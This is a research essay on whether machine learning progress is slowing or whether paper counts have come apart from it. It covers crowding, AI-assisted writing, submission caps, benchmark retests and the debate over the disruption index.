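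Large AI projects also need many people to build software, prepare data and run experiments, even if one person could understand the whole project. If the burden of knowledge is growing, the age at which people make their first contribution should rise. That would be a more direct test, but Harrison did not collect authors' ages. The evidence for a growing burden of knowledge in AI is therefore suggestive at best.

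### Crowding

A second possible reason is that a field can publish more than its members can absorb. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested this idea on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they compared the number of papers published with how citations were distributed.

Chu and Evans expected prevailing ideas to change less often in large fields, for two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, which pushes authors to present their work as an extension of famous papers. New ideas also compete with each other. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. If grains fall slowly, a single grain can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall too fast, many small slides interfere with each other and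 none spreads far.

Citation patterns are consistent with this account. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers changes much less from year to year when the field is large. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Over the same growth, the least-cited half's share of citations fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers receive about as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% receive about 17% fewer. New papers in large fields are also less likely to disrupt earlier work, as measured by citations.

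Field size also affects how papers become famous. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, those that reach the top 0.1% most cited typically take nine years to do so. In a field that publishes 100,000, a paper typically gets there in less than a year or not at all. Chu and Evans conclude that readers in large fields no longer discover good work gradually by following references.

Chu and Evans acknowledge that their data cannot prove that size is the cause. Fields usually grow as they age, so the cause might be maturity instead. In their supplement, they describe how a young field could try many directions until it finds a productive one, whose success then attracts more researchers. But their tests still show an effect of size after allowing for the passage of time, and even veteran researchers cite the famous papers more when their field is publishing more.

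#### Whether machine learning fits

Machine learning is large enough for the pattern Chu and Evans describe to apply. Its three largest conferences alone accepted almost 20,000 papers in 2026, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten subjects whose trends they plot individually. The alternative explanation also fits well, because neural networks, and later the transformer, proved productive before most of today's researchers entered the field.

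There is a good argument that machine learning is an exception. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post on the study, calls the study's hypothesis very plausible but exempts new tools that small laboratories can easily check, and gives deep learning as one of two examples. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) similarly links the field's unusual speed to benchmarking. If a new method beats the old one on a shared test, other researchers have a reason to adopt it whether or not it resembles a famous paper.

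Machine learning is probably only a partial exception to the effects of crowding. Chu and Evans would expect some methods in a large field to become standard within months, because the few papers that succeed there do so immediately. Benchmarks also help only the ideas that improve a score quickly. An approach that needs years of development before it can compete gets no such help, and is the kind most likely to get lost among thousands of other papers. Crowding may therefore do little to slow the improvement of current methods while making it harder for a replacement to emerge.

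Crowding of this kind could be worse than duplication. In the idea production function, λ is never below 0, so extra effort may be wasted but cannot slow progress. Chu and Evans argue that extra papers can slow a field down, because they use up the attention that a good new idea would need. Fast growth may make either problem worse. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication to matter more when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, and submissions to ICML did double in a single year.

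### What falling productivity can and cannot show

Critics mostly accept the data but dispute the measure of research productivity. Clancy illustrates the disagreement with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Because yields rose from about 100 bushels to about 150, the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. Ideas therefore got harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' definition, which uses growth rates, but not by a definition based on absolute gains.

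The choice of measure matters far more for a technology that grows exponentially. If transistor counts doubled every two years, a chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as a chip in 1971. The number of researchers rose only 18-fold, so each researcher added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per year as in 1971. Productivity therefore rose enormously when measured by transistors added per researcher, but fell 18-fold when measured by percentage growth per researcher.

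Measuring progress in percentages is more useful for forecasting AI, because most forecasts extend a trend of regular doublings, and forecasters need to know how much research it takes to sustain it. What's New Under the Sun makes a similar point about technology in general, that people have become used to steady percentage improvement and maintaining it takes more and more effort. But the finding is then about the effort needed to sustain a trend, and does not show that researchers have become worse at discovering things.

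Another objection is that researchers have changed their goals. Chip designers now work on saving energy as well as adding transistors, and some crop research aims to protect plants from drought. Clancy doubts that this can explain the whole fall in research productivity. For chip research to be as productive as ever, the share of it devoted to adding transistors would have had to drop from 100% to about 5%. The objection is stronger for machine learning papers, many of which apply existing methods to medicine, chemistry or other fields rather than try to advance the leading models.

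Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel object that the biggest advances create new kinds of technology, such as the car, and do not show up as improvements to an old one, such as a faster horse. Research on each technology could then run into diminishing returns while research as a whole does not. Bloom and colleagues' best answer is the data for the whole US economy, which should include the benefits of new technologies, and research productivity falls there too. Reasoning models, the likely cause of the 2024 speed-up in AI, may be an example of the kind of advance Guzey and Rischel describe.

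Even if productivity did fall, the data do not show why. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues that research input could rise while growth stays steady because ideas are scarcer, because research is duplicated, or because businesses are slow to adopt what researchers discover. Bloom and colleagues attribute the whole gap between research input and growth to scarcer ideas because they fix the other parameters in advance. For the US economy, the patent evidence in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* counts against scarcer ideas, because firms' patenting has kept up with their research effort.

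Changes in research institutions could also be responsible. Clancy lists explanations that include companies' retreat from basic science, the ageing of the scientific workforce, and the growing importance of citations in scientists' careers. The first two do not fit machine learning, where companies have been expanding their research and newcomers are plentiful. The growing importance of citations does fit, because people who need publications and citations have good reason to choose safe projects they can finish quickly.

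The cause matters because some causes are easier to fix than others. Better coordination could reduce duplication, and different rewards could lead researchers to take more risks. If the easy ideas are gone, neither would help much. Besiroglu's results suggest that duplication was a large part of the problem in machine learning before 2020, but a single dissertation with imperfect measures is not enough to settle it.

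None of these explanations means that progress has to stop. The essay *Draft for comment* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this does not by itself imply stagnation. Chips improved at the same rate for more than four decades while research productivity fell, because companies kept adding researchers. However, Bloom and colleagues' model predicts that progress slows if research input stops growing fast enough.

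## The view that paper counts have come apart from progress

On the third view, the number of papers no longer indicates either progress or research effort. It grows because more people want careers in machine learning, because publishing helps them advance in those careers, and because papers have become easy to write. The count would look much the same whether AI was improving quickly or slowly.

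### Production and progress

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make this argument about science in general in *Could AI slow science?* They distinguish production, such as papers, from progress, by which they mean breakthroughs in understanding. For example, before geologists knew about plate tectonics, they attributed mountains to the cooling of the Earth, and no number of papers on cooling would have shown them that continents move. The yearly number of scientific papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but they argue that progress stayed constant or slowed by every available measure. They call this the production–progress paradox.

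The evidence for this view covers science in general. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although science had far more people and money by then. Matt Clancy found that 90% of prize-winning work was less than 20 years old in 1970, but only 50% was by 2015. Either major discoveries have become rarer or recognition takes longer.

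Most of these findings concern progress per paper, researcher or dollar. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it very clear that this ratio has fallen, but less clear whether total progress has slowed.

People who hold this view suspect that the growth in papers is itself part of the problem. One reason is the crowding that Chu and Evans describe, in which the large number of papers leaves too little attention for unusual ideas. Another is that universities hire and promote people largely on counts of papers and grants, because these are easy to measure while progress can be recognised only in hindsight. This favours safe projects. Narayanan and Kapoor compare tools that speed up paper writing to extra lanes on a highway where the bottleneck is a toll booth.

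They also apply the argument to AI research, writing that some people in the field can co-author close to 100 papers a year, yet the pace of actual progress seems mostly flat. The claim about progress has held up poorly, given how fast AI has improved on both METR's time horizon and Ho and colleagues' capability scale. AI research therefore does not show the original paradox of rising production and flat progress, though most of the new papers may still contribute little to the progress.

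Papers with serious mistakes also add to the count. In a statement to two US senators, *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) report finding fundamental errors in more than 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. A common error is to train a model on the data meant for testing it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan also criticise a "benchmark culture" within AI research, where a marginal gain on a standard test gets more attention than a new approach.

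### How much AI adds to each author's output

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in Science, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of papers becoming easier to write. They analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 676,000 from the social science archive SSRN and 221,000 from the biology archive bioRxiv.

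To detect AI writing, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how the word choice changed. They counted an author as an AI adopter from the first paper whose abstract resembled the rewritten ones. They then compared how many papers adopters submitted before and after that point, using similar authors who had not adopted AI as a control group.

Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. Adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43.0% on arXiv and 89.3% on bioRxiv, while those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries increased theirs by 23.7% on arXiv. People who find it hardest to write in English seem to have gained most, which suggests that much of the increase came from easier writing rather than faster research.

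These figures may overstate the effect. Kusumegi and colleagues date AI adoption from a submitted paper, and some authors may have turned to AI because they already had a lot to write up. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish cause and effect, but they expect newer AI tools to have much larger effects than the tools in their data.

This estimate excludes the core AI fields, to separate the effect of writing tools from the growth of AI research. If the arXiv figure of 36% held for machine learning, it would still be too small to explain the latest surge. Submissions to ICML doubled in 2026, and even if every author had started using such tools that year, the tools would account for only about a third of the rise. Either today's tools increase output far more than those of 2024 did, or most of the growth came from newcomers and other causes.

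#### Polished prose as a sign of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether good writing still indicates good research. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch score, a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI writing, but a lower chance among papers with such signs.

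The same reversal appeared in machine learning. The researchers measured the quality of all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 by the scores in 28,000 reviewers' reports. Complex prose was associated with higher scores in human-written papers and lower scores in AI-assisted ones.

This shows that one sign of quality has stopped working, not that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. Reviewers therefore need more time to tell a weak paper from a strong one. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and employers, which would make it harder for newcomers to get a good idea noticed.

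### More papers from each scientist, on a narrower range of topics

AI can also do part of the research, for example by finding patterns in data. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in Nature, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this use in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts, and it identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of these used older forms of machine learning rather than today's language models.

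Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, received 4.84 times more citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. They also compared scientists with similar early careers, since people who adopt AI may differ from others to begin with, and the advantage in papers and citations remained. The size of the effect is less certain. A 2024 version of the study, cited in Kapoor and Narayanan's statement, reported 67% more papers, three times as many citations, and leadership four years sooner.

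To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a model that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took batches of papers and calculated the "knowledge extent" of each:

KE = max ‖p_i − c‖

Here p_i is the position of paper i, c is the average position of the batch, and KE is the distance from that average to the farthest paper. The median KE was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, and it was smaller in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other. Hao and colleagues conclude that scientists who use AI concentrate on popular problems with plentiful data and build little on each other's work.

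A 4.63% contraction is small next to a threefold difference in output. It was also measured by comparing batches of papers, not the full range of topics a field covers. If AI lets scientists publish much more, the field may still reach more topics, but each new topic would take more papers. Paper counts would then be a worse guide to the breadth of research, but this wouldn't show that research had narrowed overall.

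Other evidence suggests that AI can broaden research. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previous structural information rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. Early-stage drug development has not shifted in the same way so far. AlphaFold supplied information where none existed, which may be why it drew researchers towards neglected proteins rather than problems with plentiful data.

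Writing assistants do not seem to narrow what authors read, either. In Kusumegi and colleagues' study, researchers were 11.9% more likely to cite books after adopting them, and the works they cited were on average about four months newer and slightly less famous. This is weak evidence against the worry that a very large number of papers must drive everyone back to the same few classics.

Hao and colleagues excluded computer science, where researchers develop AI methods as well as use them, so their results are indirect evidence about machine learning. They do show that individual scientists can have strong reasons to adopt a tool even if the field gains much less from it.

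### Rules against thin papers

Organisations that process these papers have started to limit submissions. Since October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person only two a month. Announcing the rule, Boboris explained that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. With AI, that limit may no longer hold. arXiv describes the rule as a temporary measure while it works out what pace is reasonable. Submissions in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support requests, more than one for every five papers.

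In an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 闻乐 (2026) relays arXiv's complaint about "thin" papers, which have little content and a narrow scope, and "salami" papers, which are slices of a single study that could have been one paper.

The limit covers all subjects and includes rejected papers, but theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out on the social network Mathstodon that it applies only to the person who submits. A team of five can still submit ten papers a month and put all five names on each. This may be one reason submissions rose again in October, the rule's first month, as Times Higher Education reported. Another possibility is that few people had been submitting more than two papers a month, which would mean the growth comes from many authors rather than a few prolific ones.

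Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have, rather than on how much science people do. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can go from question to result in days, but is subject to the same limit as someone who submits filler. If the limit starts to reduce submissions, arXiv's totals will become harder to interpret because they will partly reflect the limit.

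#### What conferences see in their submissions

ICML's programme chairs, Agarwal and colleagues, direct their 2026 rules at what they call "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers that vary slightly on one theme. An author's submissions on related topics must now cite and discuss each other, so that reviewers can see how much each one adds. If an author breaks this rule, the chairs may reject all of that author's submissions. They may also reject all of a co-author's submissions, even if the co-author did not know about the offence. The chairs say that generative AI has made the problem worse, but they do not estimate how many submissions are thinly sliced.

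For 2027, ICLR will limit each author to 20 submissions, and authors may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review. ICLR's chairs say that experienced reviewers are in short supply, that AI can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot check the claims in them, and that established researchers also feel pressure to publish more.

Extremely prolific authors explain little of the surge. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors had more than 20 submissions in 2026, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. Papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors matter much more, because they made up about a fifth of submissions. Among papers that went through full review, ICLR accepted those without a qualified reviewer at about half the rate of the others, so they probably made up no more than about a ninth of accepted papers (0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8)).

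So this group inflates submissions more than accepted papers. The chairs write that many of these papers clearly contained low-quality or AI-generated material, but that many others were excellent. Reviewers still seem able to tell the difference to some extent, though it takes them considerable time.

The most blatant cases are easier to count. ICLR's chairs searched the 2026 submissions for references to publications that do not exist. They used software to flag suspicious entries, had at least three people check each flagged paper, and rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference. They do not report how many there were, but ICLR rejected only about 4% of submissions for rule violations of all kinds. Papers with fake references are therefore a small part of the surge, though careful authors can easily remove such references and still leave the rest to AI.

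### Whether published gains survive a fair comparison

A paper can also look like progress because its authors compared a new method with a badly prepared old one. In machine learning, other researchers can test this by rerunning both methods under the same conditions.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) did so for optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, during training. AdamW had been the standard choice for years, although many papers had proposed alternatives that supposedly trained language models to the same result 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

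Wen and colleagues tested ten optimizers on models of four sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, with different amounts of training data. They tuned settings such as the size of each update step separately for each optimizer, because good settings for one can be poor for another. They also compared the models only at the end of training, since an optimizer that leads halfway through may finish behind.

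Under these conditions, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast for the largest, which reduces the training needed by about 9%. Poor tuning of AdamW in the original papers explains much of the difference between these speed-ups and the larger ones they reported. For a small model, choosing a better step size for a widely used AdamW recipe could double the training speed, which is as much as the most optimistic papers claimed for a new optimizer.

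Some of the progress was real. The fastest optimizers, including Muon and Soap, all use matrices to adjust the parameters in a layer together, instead of scaling each parameter's update separately. But their advantage shrank as models grew, and the largest model tested was small by the standards of leading laboratories.

#### Reasoning scores

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined claims, made in many papers, that reinforcement learning improved small language models at competition mathematics. A common test was AIME 2024, an American competition with only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

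Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model gets different scores on different runs. On small tests, the researchers found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Even at 5 points, the difference between two runs of the same model has a standard deviation of about 7 points (5 times the square root of 2). If a paper runs each model once and reports a 5-point gain, that gain may therefore be due entirely to chance. Scores also changed with the wording of the prompt, the software and the hardware.

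The researchers then retested published models with the same software, hardware and prompts, and averaged the results over several runs. Most of the reinforcement learning methods applied to a popular compact version of DeepSeek-R1 did not meaningfully improve it, though one called DeepScaleR did. Training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model produced gains that held up better and carried over to other tests.

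Reinforcement learning was central to the reasoning models that probably caused the 2024 speed-up. The retest covered small open models, not the large training runs at leading companies, so it does not show that reinforcement learning doesn't work. The result is more relevant to paper counts, because several groups each published a paper that reported improving the same starting model, and a fair test found that most had improved it little or not at all.

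Similar findings predate AI-written papers. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested methods for teaching neural networks to judge how similar two images are. Papers on these methods had reported large advances over more than a decade, but under equal conditions the improvement was marginal at best.

All three teams chose areas where they had reason to doubt the published results, so their findings cannot be used to estimate the share of machine learning papers whose gains would disappear. They do show that dozens of papers can report steady progress in an area that has made very little.

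### Smaller gains with each new record

Even when improvements are real, later ones tend to be smaller. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) measured this in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, using 1,552 record-breaking results on 435 machine learning benchmarks up to November 2021. They developed their method on a larger set of records from speedrunning, the sport of finishing a video game as fast as possible.

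They did not measure gains in plain percentage points, because a model close to a perfect score has little room left to improve. Instead they converted each error rate R into log-odds, log(R/(1−R)). On this scale, cutting errors from 2% to 1% counts about as much as cutting them from 20% to 11%. They then fitted this equation:

log(gain) = α + β·log(t) + ε

Here t is the improvement's position in the benchmark's series of records, α sets the size of the first improvement, and ε is random variation. In this equation β is the rate at which gains shrink, not idea difficulty. Its average value was −0.573, so a typical gain becomes about 33% smaller each time the number of records doubles. The tenth improvement is typically about a quarter the size of the first.

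For speedruns the exponent was −1.30. Gains that shrink that quickly add up to a finite total, so players approach a best possible time. With an exponent of −0.573, the total keeps growing without limit, although each doubling of the number of records eventually adds only about a third to it. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that the benchmarks were far from exhausted, but they could not rule out a steeper, exponential decline because few benchmarks had more than a handful of records.

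The tenth paper to report a new best score on a benchmark typically contributes much less than the first, which weakens the case for measuring progress by counting such papers. Although returns diminish with each record, progress over time can continue at the same speed if records come more often.

### Why many weak papers may be worth having

Defenders of the surge can accept nearly all of this evidence. Nobody knows beforehand which idea will be the next transformer, and if most attempts fail or achieve little, producing more successes may require many more failures.

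The average quality of papers is a poor guide to the best ones. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 10 of them important, and then adds another 1,000 a year, of which only 2 are important. Research productivity falls, because the share of important papers drops from 1% to 0.6%, but progress speeds up, because the field now produces 12 important papers a year instead of 10.

Benchmark records also vary greatly in size. In Erdil and Sevilla's fit, the random term has a standard deviation of 1.08 on a logarithmic scale, so about one record in six is at least three times as large as a typical record at the same point in the series. If their model is right, the largest tenth of records contributes about 42% of the total gain. These figures cover only papers that set a record, and contributions are probably even more unequal across all papers, since most set none.

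Small papers may also matter because later work builds on them. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in the position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that major advances often come from chains of small, clear steps. The argument rests on the history and sociology of science rather than on measurement, and it defends only some of the new papers. A simple experiment that isolates why a method works can help other researchers even if it breaks no record, but the fourth paper split from a single study cannot. Diaz-Rodriguez thinks reviewers often favour the wrong papers because they treat large models and elaborate theory as signs of depth.

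The numerical example assumes that the additional papers don't draw attention away from the original 10 important ones, which critics dispute. Reviewers who spend time on weak submissions have less for strong ones, and Chu and Evans found that new papers in large fields are less likely to become widely known. If the second thousand papers caused readers to overlook 3 of the 12 important ones, the field would be worse off, with 9 instead of the original 10. Nobody has measured this loss for machine learning.

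More attempts also help only if researchers can recognise the successes, and the retests cast doubt on whether they can. Suppose 20 groups each publish a method for mathematical reasoning that does not improve on the original model, and each tests its method once, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of the 20 will appear about 9 points better than it is. With 100 groups, the apparent gain rises to about 12.5 points. Without repeated runs and equal conditions, more papers make the best published result look better even when nothing has improved.

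## Whether AI research is becoming less disruptive

Citations, unlike paper counts, give some indication of which papers changed what other researchers do. People who study science use them to estimate whether new work replaces older work or adds to it. By the most common measure, science as a whole has become less disruptive since 1945, though researchers disagree about how much of that decline is real. There is less evidence for AI, and most of it covers only the years before the recent surge in papers.

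### How the CD index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the CD index for patents in 2017. CD stands for consolidation and destabilization. If a new paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite the new paper and stop citing the work it drew on. If it strengthens the earlier work, they should go on citing both. The index turns this into a score:

CD = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

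N_F, N_B and N_R count later papers, usually from the five years after publication. N_F counts those that cite the new paper but none of its references, N_B counts those that cite both the new paper and at least one of its references, and N_R counts those that cite at least one of the references but not the new paper. The score is 1 if all the later papers fall in N_F, and −1 if they all fall in N_B.

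Suppose 6 later papers cite only the new paper, 2 cite both it and its references, and 12 cite only the references. The score is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2. Now suppose the field grows and 80 more papers cite only the references. N_R, the number of papers that cite only the references, rises to 92, and the score drops to 4/100, or 0.04. The new paper now looks one fifth as disruptive, even though the same eight papers cite it in the same way.

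Growth lowers the score when later papers mostly cite the older work, as Chu and Evans found they do in large fields. If citations to the new paper had instead grown in the same proportion as citations to its references, the score would have stayed at 0.2.

If a paper has no recorded references, no later paper can cite them, so N_B and N_R are both zero. The score is then N_F/N_F, which equals 1 as soon as anyone cites the paper. A routine article can therefore get the highest possible score because a database omits its reference list.

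### The fall since 1945

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* in Nature. They calculated the disruption index for 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, and the average fell for both. According to a research inventory by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, they also found the same trend in four other databases and supporting evidence in the wording of papers and patents. Newspapers took the result as a sign that science was running out of breakthroughs.

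#### Records without references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline to papers and patents with no recorded references. A bug in the plotting software had left these out of two charts in the original study. The charts were missing 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, although the averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed everything with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

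Papers without recorded references have a large effect on the average score because most other papers score close to zero. If their share falls by ten percentage points, the average falls by almost 0.1, even if researchers cite each other as before. Holst and colleagues found that this share fell over time. They also looked up 100 of these papers at random and found that 93 had reference lists the database had missed. On this account, the decline in the average score mostly reflects better record-keeping.

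They then randomly rearranged the citations while keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. The average score in this scrambled network fell almost exactly as it did in the real one. Random citations contain no information about disruption, so some of the fall must come from the structure of the data.

The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They accept that the charts were wrong but point out that the error did not affect their averages. They had deliberately included papers without references because some foundational papers cite nothing. One example is the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on what physicists now call quantum entanglement.

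Park and colleagues' main argument uses their critics' own statistical model, which treats papers without references as a separate group. Under that model, the average paper's disruption score in the original data still falls by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, and the average patent's falls by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. Park and colleagues compare the decline for papers to the gap between an average paper, which scores 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131.

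Park and colleagues also fault the data behind much of the critique. Holst and colleagues had used SciSciNet, a public database in which 23.1% of works have a score of 1, compared with 4.3% in the commercial Web of Science. About a fifth of the SciSciNet records that Park and colleagues could check were not research, including editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. The share of such material fell from 40% to 8% between 1945 and 2010, which could explain why records without references became rarer. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. The original study had excluded the other three.

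The reply is convincing on the quality of SciSciNet, but it does not answer the whole critique. Holst and colleagues also removed the papers with a score of 1 from the Web of Science data, and the curve became nearly flat there too. The remaining disagreement is mostly about size. A fall of 0.082 is small on a scale from −1 to 1 but large compared with typical scores. With 22 million papers, even a tiny trend is statistically significant. Park and colleagues also express the fall as 15.5 percentile points, but percentiles make small changes look big when most papers have nearly the same score.

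Nature published the critique on 12 August 2026 with a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2026). The critics had softened their title. The preprint's title called data errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline, while the published title, as listed by VUB (2026), the lead author's university in Brussels, says they "can partially drive" it. VUB's technology transfer office writes that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, while INSEAD, the business school where Park works, writes that it remains large. The published title is the easiest of these positions to defend, because missing references exaggerated the fall but probably did not cause all of it.

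#### Longer reference lists

Even a perfect database would not make scores from different decades comparable. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, show why by rewriting the formula:

CD = CD_nok / (1 + N_R/(N_F + N_B))

CD_nok is a version of the index that ignores papers that cite a paper's references but not the paper itself. It equals (N_F − N_B)/(N_F + N_B). In the earlier example it is 4/8, or 0.5, whether N_R is 12 or 92. Dividing 0.5 by 1 + 12/8 gives the full index of 0.2 when N_R is 12, and dividing it by 1 + 92/8 gives 0.04 when N_R is 92.

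CD_nok can never be greater than 1, but the number it is divided by has no limit. That number grows as reference lists get longer, because a paper with more references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them. Articles in Nature averaged 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. As lists get longer, scores drift towards zero, even if new papers replace old ones as often as ever. Petersen and colleagues call the underlying growth in citations "citation inflation".

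Petersen and colleagues looked for the effect in the journal PNAS, which from 2011 to 2015 published some of its articles in a longer, online-only format. The two formats were otherwise nearly identical, so a difference in scores should come from the longer reference lists, and they report that the comparison confirms this. They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, allowing for the length of reference lists and other changes. The remaining trend was too small to matter, and scores rose slightly from 2005 to 2015. A version of the study appeared in the Journal of Informetrics in 2025.

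Wu and colleagues object that the steepest part of the decline came between 1945 and 1990, before this analysis starts. They add that the analysis leaves out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may include some of the most disruptive work. Both points are fair for the history of science since the Second World War, but they matter less for AI, where the dispute is about the last 10 or 20 years.

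In their 2025 reply, Park and colleagues also recalculated the trend with CD_nok, which removes N_R. Scores still fell in the real citation network and stayed flat in the scrambled one, which rules out the most direct effect of longer reference lists. But the more references a paper lists, the more likely it is that later work citing the paper will also cite one of them, which moves that citation from N_F to N_B. More self-citation has the same effect. Neither problem would show up in the scrambled network, because random citations almost never link a later paper to both a paper and its references.

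#### The inventory of 105 studies

Most other studies also find a decline. Wu and colleagues followed up 1,587 works that cite one of four well-known articles on disruption and searched for more by hand. They found 105 studies that report a trend over time, the large majority of which report a decline. Three of the inventory's five authors wrote the 2023 paper, so it is not an independent review, and they generally defend that paper. For example, they include Holst and colleagues' critique with a note that the critics' own model shows a statistically significant decline.

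The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies suggests. The inventory lists 20 of them under one database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and many use the same formula. If reference lists are incomplete or getting longer, all of these studies will share the resulting bias.

Studies that don't use citations are more informative. They find declining disruptiveness when they measure the wording of US patents, the similarity of car models and mobile phones to earlier products, and recordings of Brazilian forró music. Missing references can't explain these declines. But car models and music provide little evidence about research, and the text measures are also limited because vocabulary changes with fashion as well as with ideas.

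Wu and colleagues also list exceptions, often in young or fast-changing fields. Fetal surgery became more disruptive between 1975 and 2021. Economics papers that use machine learning are more disruptive than other economics papers, and the gap widened after 2010. They take such exceptions as evidence that the general decline is real, arguing that a measurement error would affect every field alike. But reference habits and the quality of records also differ between fields, which weakens this argument. The exceptions do show that a general decline does not have to apply to AI.

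### AI papers and patents

Several studies measure disruption within AI, and they appear to disagree about recent years. The most favourable result among the studies reviewed here comes from *Will Affiliation Diversity Promote the Disruptiveness of Papers in Artificial Intelligence?* (Tang, Li and Yi, 2024), which covers 646,100 AI papers from 1950 to 2019. According to Wu and colleagues, disruptiveness fell steadily until 2014 and then showed "startling upward trends" as deep learning took over.

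This rebound may be a misreading. The abstract by Tang and colleagues uses the phrase "startling upward trends" to describe the diversity of authors' affiliations, and does not mention a rise in disruptiveness. Its main finding suggests the opposite: papers whose authors had diverse affiliations were 1.75% less disruptive than the rest. The inventory does refer to a chart of disruptiveness, so diversity and disruptiveness may both have risen after 2014, but the evidence for a rebound is much weaker than the entry suggests.

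Even if the chart does show a rise, there are two reasons to be cautious about it. The data come from Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft stopped updating at the end of 2021, so papers published after 2016 lack a full five years of citations. The scores are also percentiles, according to the inventory, and percentiles magnify small changes.

The other long-run studies in the inventory all report a decline:

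| Study, as Wu and colleagues summarise it | Material | Period | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Zutphen (2023) | AI papers in Web of Science | 1980–2020 | Still declining in the most recent years |
| Kun Tang and colleagues (2024) | 665,000 papers by AI researchers | 1961–2023 | Declining |
| Cao and Cai (2026) | US patents on AI | 1976–2020 | Declining for two decades in nearly all branches of AI |

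Van Zutphen's study is a master's thesis, and its result may differ from the reported rebound because of the choice of database. Web of Science covers journals better than it covers conferences and arXiv, where most machine learning papers appear. If deep learning made AI research more disruptive after 2014, the change would have been most visible in the papers Web of Science is most likely to miss.

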